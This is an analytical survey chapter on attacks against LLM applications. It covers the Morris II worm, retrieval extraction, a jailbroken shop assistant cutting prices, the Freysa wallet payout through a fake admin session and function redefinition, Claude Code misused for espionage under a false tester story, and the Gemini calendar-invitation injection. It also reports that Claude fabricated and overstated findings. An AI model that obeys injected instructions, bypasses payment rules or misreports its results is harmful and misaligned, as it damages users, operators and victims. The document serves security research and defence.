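Much of the stolen data was wrong. In a version of the attack that collected only email addresses, 26 per cent of the addresses in the drafts were absent from the context when the model read ten emails, and 37 per cent when it read a hundred. Gemini often made up an address from a colleague's name. The main experiment counted a theft as successful if a single item was real, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much usable information the worm would expose.

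### Whole documents from a medical chatbot

Six months after the first Morris II paper, the same researchers examined what a jailbreak adds to an attack on a single application that uses retrieval. For *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), they built a medical chatbot that answered questions using 1,000 stored conversations between real patients and doctors. Earlier attacks on such stores could confirm that a particular document was there or extract single items such as phone numbers, but with a jailbreak the researchers extracted whole documents.

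For each question, the chatbot's code retrieved up to 20 conversations and gave them to the model, which would normally use them to write one answer. The attacker, an ordinary user of the chatbot, used a role-play prompt to tell the model to print the conversations instead. He varied the rest of each message so that the search would return conversations he had not yet seen.

After 800 messages, the attacker had extracted 80.6 per cent of the store. Two simpler ways of varying the message extracted less than 20 per cent, so much of the attack's success came from steering the search rather than from the jailbreak. When the code retrieved only five documents per question, the share fell to 43.4 per cent. With a different embedding algorithm, the attacker extracted 98.8 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 99.8). Of the three models tested, the attack extracted the least from Gemini 1.0 Pro,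 42.9 per cent of the store, because the model printed only about 4 of the 20 documents on average. The attacker had to know which embedding algorithm the chatbot used and be able to run it.

The chatbot's code would already fetch any conversation in the store for any user, and the jailbreak made the model pass on more of the fetched text. Without the jailbreak, a user might still have pieced together some of the contents from ordinary answers, but far more slowly. Limiting the number of questions per user would slow the attack, although Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts.

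Limits of that kind would not stop the email worm, which needs only one message per victim. The researchers compared six safeguards and found that only one, storing nothing but content written by trusted people, would prevent the worm completely. For an email assistant, this could mean storing the mail Ben sends but not the mail he receives. The assistant would then write worse drafts because it would know only one side of his correspondence.

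### The Virtual Donkey detector

In the revised Morris II paper, Cohen and colleagues propose a detector that works without changing the mailbox. They call it the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. A worm has to copy itself into the draft, so the detector compares the draft with each email that the model has just read and measures how much of the wording they share. A small classifier uses the highest scores to decide whether the draft contains a worm. If it does, the application warns the user before the email goes out. The detector doesn't need a second call to a language model, so it is fast and takes little compute.

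The researchers trained and tested the detector on 10,000 drafts, half of them written with the worm in the model's input. On the test portion, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless drafts. They then changed the attack or the emails without retraining the detector. The table gives the results at the detector's default setting, and the false alarms at a setting strict enough to catch every worm.

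| Test | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms when every worm is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Worm that gives the sender a cowboy's voice | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a supermarket | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
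| Original worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The paper calls the detector robust against unfamiliar worms, and at the default setting it performed well on Enron mail. It did noticeably worse on another person's correspondence, where it flagged one in eight harmless drafts. The paper also argues that a worm detector must catch every worm. By that standard the detector fails four of the five new tests, because catching every worm means flagging at least half of the harmless emails, and a user who gets that many false warnings will soon ignore them.

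But the last column may be too harsh, because the researchers counted a draft as a worm whenever the model had read the worm, whether or not the draft contained a copy. Some of the drafts hardest to catch may have contained no copy and been unable to infect anyone.

A more serious weakness is that the detector looks for shared wording. The researchers say it might be vulnerable to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and designs the worm to avoid it, but they did not test this. They describe the detector as a way to make attacks more laborious. Brodt and colleagues add that a detector of this kind acts only after the first infection, and that its maintainers would have to keep updating it as worms change.

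### Real products and later worms

Nobody released Morris II on a real email service. The researchers accessed commercial models through the providers' ordinary interfaces, but used their own assistant and chatbot. They argue that Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace have the features the worm needs, and they cite earlier research showing that Copilot automatically indexes incoming messages. That makes an attack on those products plausible, but the experiments did not include their filters. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain.

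In April 2025, *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the email attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and reported that it still worked. Later worms moved beyond email drafts, and Brodt and colleagues describe three of them:

- **Prompt Infection** (October 2024) passed from agent to agent within a system of several agents.
- **AgentHopper** (December 2025) spread between AI coding assistants through the shared repositories in which programmers keep their code.
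- **ZombieAgent** (January 2026) attacked ChatGPT itself through an email or file. It wrote its instructions into long-term memory, so it did not depend on a lucky search as Morris II did.

According to the same survey, none of the three used role-play, so a self-copying prompt evidently does not need a persona to make the model comply. Prompt Infection told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the other two got around the applications' controls.

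*AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. The paper dismisses Morris II as a "toy" sandbox demonstration that makes a single hop and stops once the search no longer returns the infected email. The criticism of the search is fair, but the single-hop criticism leaves out Morris II's 20-step chains, although those were simulated and assumed that retrieval would succeed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extended the idea to worms that spread between agent platforms, again in a controlled research environment.

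*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a worm that carries out its attacks with a locally hosted language model. The model analyzes each machine the worm reaches, devises an attack for it, and tries another if the first fails. The worm attacks the machines themselves, whereas Morris II has to get an email assistant to follow its instructions. The researchers tested it inside a sealed virtual network, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*.

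## A shopping assistant and a cryptocurrency wallet attacked by their own users (2024)

The sender of the Morris II email needed someone else to use an infected assistant. In two other cases from 2024, the attacker was a user of the application, typing into the same chat window as everyone else. One was a laboratory demonstration on a shopping assistant. The other was a public contest in which an AI agent paid out about $47,000 that it was instructed never to release.

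A user who jailbreaks an ordinary chatbot gains little. In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) point out that most of the forbidden information is available on the web, and that nobody profits from making a chatbot insult them. They argue that a user can gain more when a program uses the model's output to decide what to do next, because whoever controls the output then controls the program.

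### The shopping assistant

The researchers, who had also built Morris II, wrote a chatbot for an online shop using a design called plan-and-execute. The model receives a customer's request, a description of the available tools and an example, then writes a plan with one tool call per step. Ordinary code then carries out the steps in order and passes the result of each to the next. Developers like this design because they don't have to program a separate procedure for everything a customer might ask.

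The chatbot had three tools. The first called the model again to turn the request into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The second ran the query on the shop's database, and the third formatted the result as an answer. If a customer asked for a watch under 200 dollars, the model wrote a query for products with "watch" in the name and a price below 200.

The model needs information about the database's contents to write such queries, so its prompt described a table of products, with their prices and shipping costs, and a table of accounts, with each customer's name, balance, address and phone number. The prompt also defined the model's job as writing queries that give customers the information they need. It contained no rule against changing the data, and the second tool's description did not restrict that tool to reading.

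### Reconnaissance by the jailbroken model

The attacker in the demonstration knew none of this. His message began with a role-play jailbreak from a public code repository, in which the model becomes an all-knowing being that obeys the user and no law. This persona is much closer to DAN than to the mild one in Morris II. The rest of the message used general questions and instructions, with no mention of shopping, to lead the model to work out what kind of assistant it was, what sensitive information it could see, and how it could benefit the user financially at the system's expense. He then told it to pick one of these actions and carry it out.

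The model received this message twice, first to make a plan and then to write the query. The plan had the usual three steps, so the jailbreak took effect only in the second call. In that call, the model described itself as a shopping assistant, listed five possible actions, chose to change prices, and wrote an SQL command that would cut the price of every product by 10 per cent for all customers. The attacker had not asked for anything so specific.

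Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first attack to demonstrate reconnaissance explicitly. Many attackers skip this stage because they write their prompt for one particular application and decide beforehand what the prompt should do. The shop's attacker didn't need to know the application in advance, because the builder had already described its tools and tables to the model and he could have the model use that description. Cohen and colleagues use the result to dispute the idea that keeping an application's prompts secret can protect it.

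The model's survey was not very accurate, however. Its list of the private information within reach included credit card numbers, browsing histories, private messages and medical records, none of which appeared in the shop's prompt. The names, addresses and phone numbers it listed were real. Cohen and colleagues treat the list as proof that the model could identify the assets, but it looks more like a guess about what websites generally hold. The attack could still go ahead because the products table did have a price column. If the model had gone after the credit cards, the database would have returned an error. An attacker who lets the model choose the target risks such failures but can try again.

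The published evidence is also thin. Cohen and colleagues give one example, with no success rate, and don't name the model. They print the SQL command but no altered price list. The model's reply also contained its answers to the other questions, and they don't explain how the code separated the command from the rest. An alternative prompt in the appendix has the model treat the survey questions as notes and return a single action. The example shows that a jailbroken model can find a harmful command in an application the attacker has never seen, but not how often this would work or whether a real shop would run the command.

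### Database permissions

The jailbreak removed the limits set by the job description in the prompt and by whatever training made the model reluctant to harm the shop. As with Morris II, the researchers report no trial without the role-play. Since the prompt did not forbid price changes, a plain request for a discount might have been enough.

A read-only database account would have blocked the price cut even with the model jailbroken. Cohen and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they wanted to show a model carrying out a whole attack in an unknown environment, and that database security is a separate issue. This is fair as a claim about models, but database security determines whether the shop loses money. Their list of countermeasures omits database permissions and consists of shorter user inputs, a cap on calls to the model, and detectors for jailbreaks and self-copying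 prompts.

The first of these, a limit on input length, might have worked quite well here, because the persona alone ran to several hundred words, far more than a shopper needs to ask for a watch. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would look for shorter jailbreaks. An assistant that has to read long emails or documents also can't use such a limit.

A read-only account would not be enough either, because the model could still look up other customers' addresses and balances. In the example in the shop's prompt, the customer's ID number is part of the text, so the code would have to identify the customer from the login instead, as with the refund tool, and return only that customer's rows. Better still, the builder could give an assistant that only searches for products no access to the accounts table. This would also leave less for a jailbroken model to discover, which matters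 because Brodt and colleagues found no defences aimed specifically at reconnaissance.

A shop that takes orders by chat has to let the assistant make some changes, but its builder can provide a narrow function that accepts a product number and looks up the price itself, so that the model never runs its own SQL. *Generative AI Security* (2024), published six months before the demonstration, is stricter. It recommends that builders not allow models to take highly sensitive actions at all until better defences exist, and gives spending money and disclosing sensitive information as examples.

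### An endless loop in an email assistant

Cohen and colleagues also used a jailbreak to cause a denial of service, which keeps an application too busy to serve its users. Brodt and colleagues list this attack and the price cut in the same row of their table, under direct prompt injection, but the two had different targets and attackers. The denial of service hit an email assistant and came from an outsider who sent its user a message.

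That attacker did need to know the application's design. He could have learned it by taking apart a downloaded copy or by getting the application to reveal its prompts. The assistant answered meeting requests by looking for a free date, drafting a reply and using the model to check whether the draft was safe to send. If the check failed, the assistant had the model rephrase the draft and then repeated the check.

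The attacker's email contained a role-play similar to the one in Morris II. It told the model to copy the instructions into its reply and to write about American politics. The checking step judged the draft unsafe. The rephrasing step then read the copied instructions and produced another political draft, which also failed the check, so the application kept repeating the two steps. The operator paid for a model call at each step, and the user never got a reply to send.

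The checking step gave the correct result every time. The role-play overrode the instructions to write an acceptable reply and to repair an unacceptable one, but the loss came from code that set no limit on repair attempts. Stopping after three attempts and showing the user a warning would have ended the attack. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar cap on the number of calls to the model.

The attacker who aimed at one particular loop had to know the design. The shop's attacker did not, because he specified only that the result should benefit him and left the model to find a way. But he gave up control over the outcome, and the result was a 10 per cent discount for everybody, which a thief would probably not have chosen.

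### The Freysa contest

On 22 November 2024, the organisers of a game called Freysa put an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, instructed it never to transfer the funds, and invited the public to persuade it to do so. Players paid for each message in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost 10 dollars and the fee rose by 0.78 per cent with each message after that, up to 4,500 dollars. Seventy per cent of the fees went into the prize pool.

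According to Willison (2024), 195 people sent 482 messages, and the price had reached 444.36 dollars when the game ended. The winner, playing as p0pular.eth, received the whole pool. The Decoder reports the amount as 13.19 ether and The Block as 47,316.05 dollars.

The payout was a prize rather than a theft, since the organisers had deliberately connected the payment tool so that somebody could win. Much of the money came from the losing players' fees. In PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, Seth Geftic, a security executive at Huntress, similarly called the event a crypto game and not simply a flaw in a financial application. Brodt and colleagues count it as the first real-world financial impact of promptware, which is true in the sense that real money moved.

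The contest is still useful evidence, because the rule was simple and the players had a strong reason to break it. The rule held for 481 messages. One of them, which The Block quotes, assured the agent that paying out would help build trust between itself and humanity. Many of the other attempts were surely no better, so the count is a poor measure of how robust the model was. But even a limit that held 481 times out of 482 would be useless here, because a single failure emptied the wallet.

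The rising fee was a limit set in ordinary code, and it made repeated attempts expensive. It also increased the prize, so by the end a player could pay 444 dollars to send a message that might win more than a hundred times as much.

The players did not need to do reconnaissance because the organisers had published the system prompt and source code. Anyone could see that the agent had two functions for deciding a player's request. The function approveTransfer released the prize, and rejectTransfer turned the player down.

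### Administrator role-play or tool confusion?

Brodt and colleagues describe the winning message as "role-playing as an administrator" in their text, but list the method of privilege escalation as "Tool confusion" in their table. The closest thing to a primary record is a log in Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*. He extracted it from the site's source code and thinks, but isn't certain, that it is the winning conversation.

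The player's message in the log opens with lines that imitate one session ending and another starting at an administrator's terminal. He then tells the model to reply only with a tool call, which leaves no room for a written refusal. Next he redefines the two functions, claiming that approveTransfer accepts money coming into the treasury and rejectTransfer handles money going out. Finally, he offers to contribute 100 dollars. The model called approveTransfer to accept this nonexistent contribution, and the code sent him the pool.

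Both descriptions by Brodt and colleagues have some basis in this log. The Decoder, which they cite, reports that the player pretended to have admin access and then redefined the function. PYMNTS attributes a similar account to the developer Jarrod Watts, who listed a new "admin session" as one of three parts of the strategy.

The player opens by imitating the text that a computer system might produce when an administrator logs in. "Role-playing" is still a poor description of this, because the message gives the model no character to play and the player doesn't speak as an administrator. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify prompt injections by how attackers construct them. They call this technique structural spoofing, which means formatting text so that it seems to come from a source with more authority, such as the system prompt. They put personas in a different class. They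 also say that most attacks combine several techniques, and the Freysa message clearly does.

"Tool confusion" describes the decisive part of the attack better. Willison and a later article about the agent, The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, both say the trick lay in the new meaning of approveTransfer. The message repeats that the agent must protect the treasury, then presents approval as a way to do so, without ever asking the agent to abandon its rule.

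This makes Freysa hard to fit with the idea of privilege as willingness. If the trick worked as the text suggests, the model misinterpreted what the function did and was no more willing to give money away than before. Brodt and colleagues can still count the result as privilege escalation, because the model used an ability that its system prompt prohibited. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, it was not a jailbreak, because they reserve that term for attacks on a model's safety training, and the ban on paying out was a rule of the application.

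Nobody seems to have tested the fake session and the redefinition separately, so we can only judge how much each mattered from the wording of one successful attempt. Geftic told PYMNTS that the winner had simply asked the model to ignore all previous instructions. That roughly describes the purpose of the fake session but leaves out the redefinition. Without it, the agent probably wouldn't have responded to an offer of money by sending its own.

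### Checks for an agent that holds money

The limit that failed in Freysa was a rule in the system prompt that no code enforced. Calling the payment function sent money out of the wallet, however the model interpreted the function's purpose. The organisers could have ensured that the agent never paid by leaving out that function, but this would have ended the game.

An agent that manages a real treasury sometimes has to make payments. Its code could restrict them to a fixed list of recipients, which would not have included p0pular.eth. The code could also hold any large payment until a person signs it. With either safeguard, the player could still have confused the model without receiving any money.

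A digital signature by the agent would not have prevented Freysa's loss, since the agent itself ordered the payment. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) addresses this problem in AP2, a protocol for AI agent payments that relies on a chain of signed mandates. It distinguishes flaws in the protocol, which can be exploited whatever the model and which designers can correct, from attacks on the model's reasoning, whose success depends on the model. Freysa lost its money to an attack on the model's reasoning. The paper proposes adding checks to the signed chain that cover the model's decision as well as the transaction. In one of the attacks it starts from, a malicious user tricks the agent into disclosing other users' credentials, so designers of such protocols now have to treat the paying customer as a possible attacker too.

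### The one-dollar car

Brodt and colleagues also mention car-dealership chatbots among the systems through which promptware can cause financial harm. They cite an article about a Chevrolet chatbot that tried to sell a $70,000 SUV for $1.

The user again got past a limit set in the model's instructions, which were meant to keep it working for the dealer. But this model could only write text. It had no function for changing a price or concluding a sale, so its offer embarrassed the dealer without transferring any property. A dealer who connected such a chatbot to an order system would need code that takes the price from the dealer's own list and ignores any figure the model writes.

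## Espionage with Claude Code under a false identity (2025)

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group of hackers who had built their own application on top of Claude Code, its coding agent, whereas the shop, the car dealer and the organisers of Freysa had run applications that a stranger could talk into breaking their rules. The hackers told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and used it to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

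The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

### The cover story and the split tasks

The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, most of them free and publicly available. They wrote a framework around it, a program that gave tasks to many copies of Claude, tracked their progress and combined the results.

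Security firms use the same tools for penetration testing, in which they break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. An attacker's commands can be identical to a tester's, but the attack is a crime because the owner has not consented. A model cannot check whether the owner has consented from inside a conversation.

According to the full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. "The key was role-play," the report says. Anthropic's shorter post of the same title says instead that the attackers told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Before describing this, the post says they broke the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and withheld their purpose.

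Either version of the story is role-play in the broad sense, but it is very different from DAN. GTG-1002 gave the model false facts under which its rules would permit the work, rather than asking it to drop those rules. Anthropic compares this to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into helping an intruder, and a human contractor might well have been deceived by the same story.

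Anthropic's description of the cover story as "key" is a judgement, because it published no test that separates the effect of the story from that of splitting the tasks. The later stages of the campaign give that judgement some support. In one example, Claude extracted password records, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. These tasks look suspicious even one at a time, so splitting alone can hardly explain why Claude carried them out. The cover story could make some of them seem innocent, because honest testers also collect passwords. Splitting probably helped to protect the story, since a copy of Claude that saw only one task had less evidence against it.

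### What the model did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and told the cover story |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and picked out the most valuable | Almost none |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
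| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it | Approved what to take out |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed their access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At its busiest, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (The post first said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later.)

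The percentage depends on what counts as work. The report applies it to tactical work, while the shorter post applies it to the whole campaign, a larger claim. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. Including those hours would presumably lower Claude's share. Klein also says that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without the model, which may be a more useful measure of Claude's contribution.

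Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which slowed them down. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude made these errors or how many hours the attackers lost to them, but it calls them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

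### An account of their own

Jailbreaking Claude gave GTG-1002 no new access, unlike a customer who jailbreaks the shop's assistant and gains the use of its refund tool. The attackers already controlled the Claude accounts, the instructions and the tools, and Claude had no login at any of the targets. The jailbreak stopped Claude from refusing to help, but the attackers still had to get into the victims' networks by conventional means, either by finding a weakness or by using a stolen password.

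Two kinds of privilege escalation therefore took place. The first was the jailbreak, which counts as escalation because Brodt and colleagues treat a model's willingness as a privilege. The second was conventional escalation inside the victims' networks, where the attackers used stolen credentials to reach accounts with more rights. The jailbreak did not itself give them access to any account, but it meant that conventional escalation took them less effort, because Claude did most of the searching and testing.

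David C's advice to put safeguards outside the model is aimed at application builders, but here the attackers built the application. That left defense to Anthropic, which could train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, and to the victims, who had to rely on ordinary security such as strong passwords.

### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, and several security researchers found its report thin. Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing products could detect the techniques it described. Indicators of compromise are traces, such as the network addresses an attacker used, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also notes their absence. Klein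 told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners but did not want to release them publicly.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked which tasks the AI had accelerated and how reliable its output was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. These would be more useful than network addresses for judging the jailbreak, because an address shows where an attack came from, not how the attacker got the model to comply. Anthropic has published none of the prompts. It has an obvious reason to withhold them, since other attackers could copy them, but without them nobody outside the company can check how much the role-play mattered.

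Others questioned who was behind the campaign and why Anthropic had publicised it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and the choice of targets, and added that the group kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

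None of these critics showed that the campaign did not happen. Their complaints mainly weaken the claims about its scale and novelty, such as the 80 to 90 per cent figure. CyberScoop's article also overstates what Anthropic claimed. It opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but 30 was roughly the number of targets.

### The bug-bounty story in Mexico

A few months later, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found a similar case while looking for traces that hackers leave online. This time an outside company had the attacker's conversations with Claude, which concerned break-ins at Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes how the attacker got the model to cooperate.

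He wrote in Spanish, told Claude to act as an elite hacker, and said he was seeking a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay for reporting flaws in their systems. He asked for a penetration test of the federal tax authority, but his rules for the test included deleting logs and command history. Claude objected that these instructions were red flags. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it wrote, adding that a real tester has to document them.

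The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written playbook, which according to Gambit got past the refusal. SC Media reports that he succeeded by writing as if he were doing authorised security research. Both accounts could be true if the playbook was written as a plan for such research. An Anthropic representative said that the attacker kept probing until something worked, and that Claude still refused some requests after the attacks had begun.

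The cover story was not enough by itself, and it failed when one detail of the request contradicted it. The attacker then succeeded by handing over a long plan at once, whereas GTG-1002 had split the work into harmless pieces. It is unclear why the plan worked. It may have looked more professional, or it may have ended a discussion in which Claude had already written down its objections. The attacker could also keep trying, like the players of Freysa, but without paying a rising fee.

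SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code carried out about 75 per cent of the remote commands sent to government computers. This figure is narrower than Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, which is a share of "work", but it is easier to check because commands can be counted.

The attacker also used OpenAI's models. Gambit says he consulted ChatGPT about moving through networks and the risk of detection. OpenAI says its tools refused his attempts to break its usage policies. Both statements could be true if the requests ChatGPT answered did not look like violations.

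### How much of the Mexican breach is confirmed

Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so this can't be a count of living taxpayers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* says that the attacks lasted until mid-February 2026 and attributes them to a small group, while SC Media describes a single hacker. Nobody has publicly identified whoever was responsible.

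Several of the reported victims deny the breach. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit stood to gain from publicity, since it published its findings alongside the news that it had raised 61 million dollars. However, Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude, and both AI companies banned accounts. This is good evidence that the models were misused, but not of how much data was stolen.

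The best evidence of an actual break-in comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. At Gambit's request, it examined more than 350 files from the attack on Monterrey's water utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that the attacker seriously compromised the utility's office network in January 2026. Trend Micro, another security company, describes two campaigns in which AI agents attacked governments and financial organisations in Latin America. One is probably the Mexican case under another name, so it should not count as a separate incident.

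The Monterrey attack also shows that a jailbreak does little to get past working access controls. The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office to the systems monitoring and controlling the utility's equipment, identified it as a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems. The attacker did get into the office network, and used only well-known techniques there.

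### How the providers found the attackers

A refusal did not end either campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002 because the group's activity was sustained. This makes sense, because the company can look at everything an account does, whereas splitting an attack hides its purpose from a model that sees only one task. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

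Anthropic later improved its classifiers, the separate programs that flag harmful use, and began working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. These measures did not stop the Mexican attacker in time. According to public reports, Gambit found him after his campaign had run for weeks. Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Its representative said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains probes that can disrupt misuse.

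The two campaigns are a small part of the misuse that Anthropic deals with. In an analysis of cyber misuse, the company counts 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators identified them. Many of these users may have needed no jailbreak, so the count doesn't measure how many claimed a false job. It also excludes accounts that nobody noticed.

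Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some use free programs that do much the same job as the framework GTG-1002 had to build. People still choose the targets and review the results. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have further safeguards. The report gives little detail on how the attackers got past Claude's refusals, so it doesn't show whether the security-tester story still works.

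One case in it suggests that checking such stories would not fully solve the problem either. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, he could have shown a provider real proof that he was a bug hunter.

Attackers have also made bans less effective by using stolen API keys, the codes a program uses to log in to an AI service. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys when he attacked European political parties and media for a month. His software switched between keys, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' paying owners. A provider looking for suspicious accounts then sees a legitimate customer making some odd requests, and when it blocks one key, the attacker can switch to another.

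## The calendar-invitation attack on Google's assistant (2025) and other ways to escalate

GTG-1002 and the Mexican attacker used Claude directly, through accounts they controlled. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attacker who never talks to the assistant. He sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and Google's Gemini assistant reads them when the victim asks about the day's events. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, Gemini then opened the windows of a flat, switched on a boiler and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

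Assistants routinely do such things for their owners, so the attacker may not have had to overcome a refusal. Brodt and colleagues still list a privilege escalation method for this attack, as they do for 33 of the 36 incidents in their survey. Only two of those 33 entries are role-play jailbreaks.

### From a calendar title to an open window

Gemini consists of several agents. One model, the orchestrator, plans how to meet the user's request and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and, on Android phones, other apps. Google had restricted how these agents could affect each other by letting only the orchestrator start an agent and having each agent pass on only its output. The calendar agent therefore could not switch on a boiler, whatever it read.

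The attack gets around this in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains instructions. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add it without asking him.
2. The victim asks Gemini about his upcoming events. The calendar agent returns the titles, and the attacker's text enters the orchestrator's input.
3. Nothing happens yet, because the text ties the action to something the user will probably do later, such as thanking the assistant.
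4. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator starts the smart-home agent or opens an app.

The delay works because the orchestrator, which is allowed to start any agent, starts the agent itself in a later turn. Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack because it requires the victim to act, but only in a way he already does several times a day. They also warn of untargeted attacks, such as a fake restaurant on Google Maps whose name contains instructions for any assistant that looks up places to eat.

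They rated 14 outcomes with a method adapted from a security standard for cars:

| Risk | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Critical | Filming the user over Zoom, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the phone |
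| Low | Disinformation |

The paper describes all 14 as demonstrated, which slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers rely on an earlier blog post for disinformation, only propose the worm, and count phishing because the link in their spam test could have led to a malicious site. The email theft sent out the subject line of one message, and the calendar theft sent out six meeting titles.

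Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores for things like equipment, expertise and preparation time, and it was "very likely" for every outcome except phishing. An attacker needs only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day. The likelihood rating reflects how easy the attack is to attempt. None of the six scores measures how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions, and the paper gives no success rate.

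The abstract says that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper's own list gives 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. (Counting the calendar and email versions of the Zoom attack separately would give 73.)

### Google's fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that the paper reprints, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It still treated them as urgent. Gemini now asks the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as controlling devices or crossing from one app to another. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It says it reran the original prompts and many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but the statement contains no figures.

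Nassi and colleagues estimate that with a combination of five safeguards they propose, no outcome would rate higher than medium. They assume that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months of work. They did not test this assumption, and their five safeguards only partly overlap with Google's.

### Whether Gemini had anything to refuse

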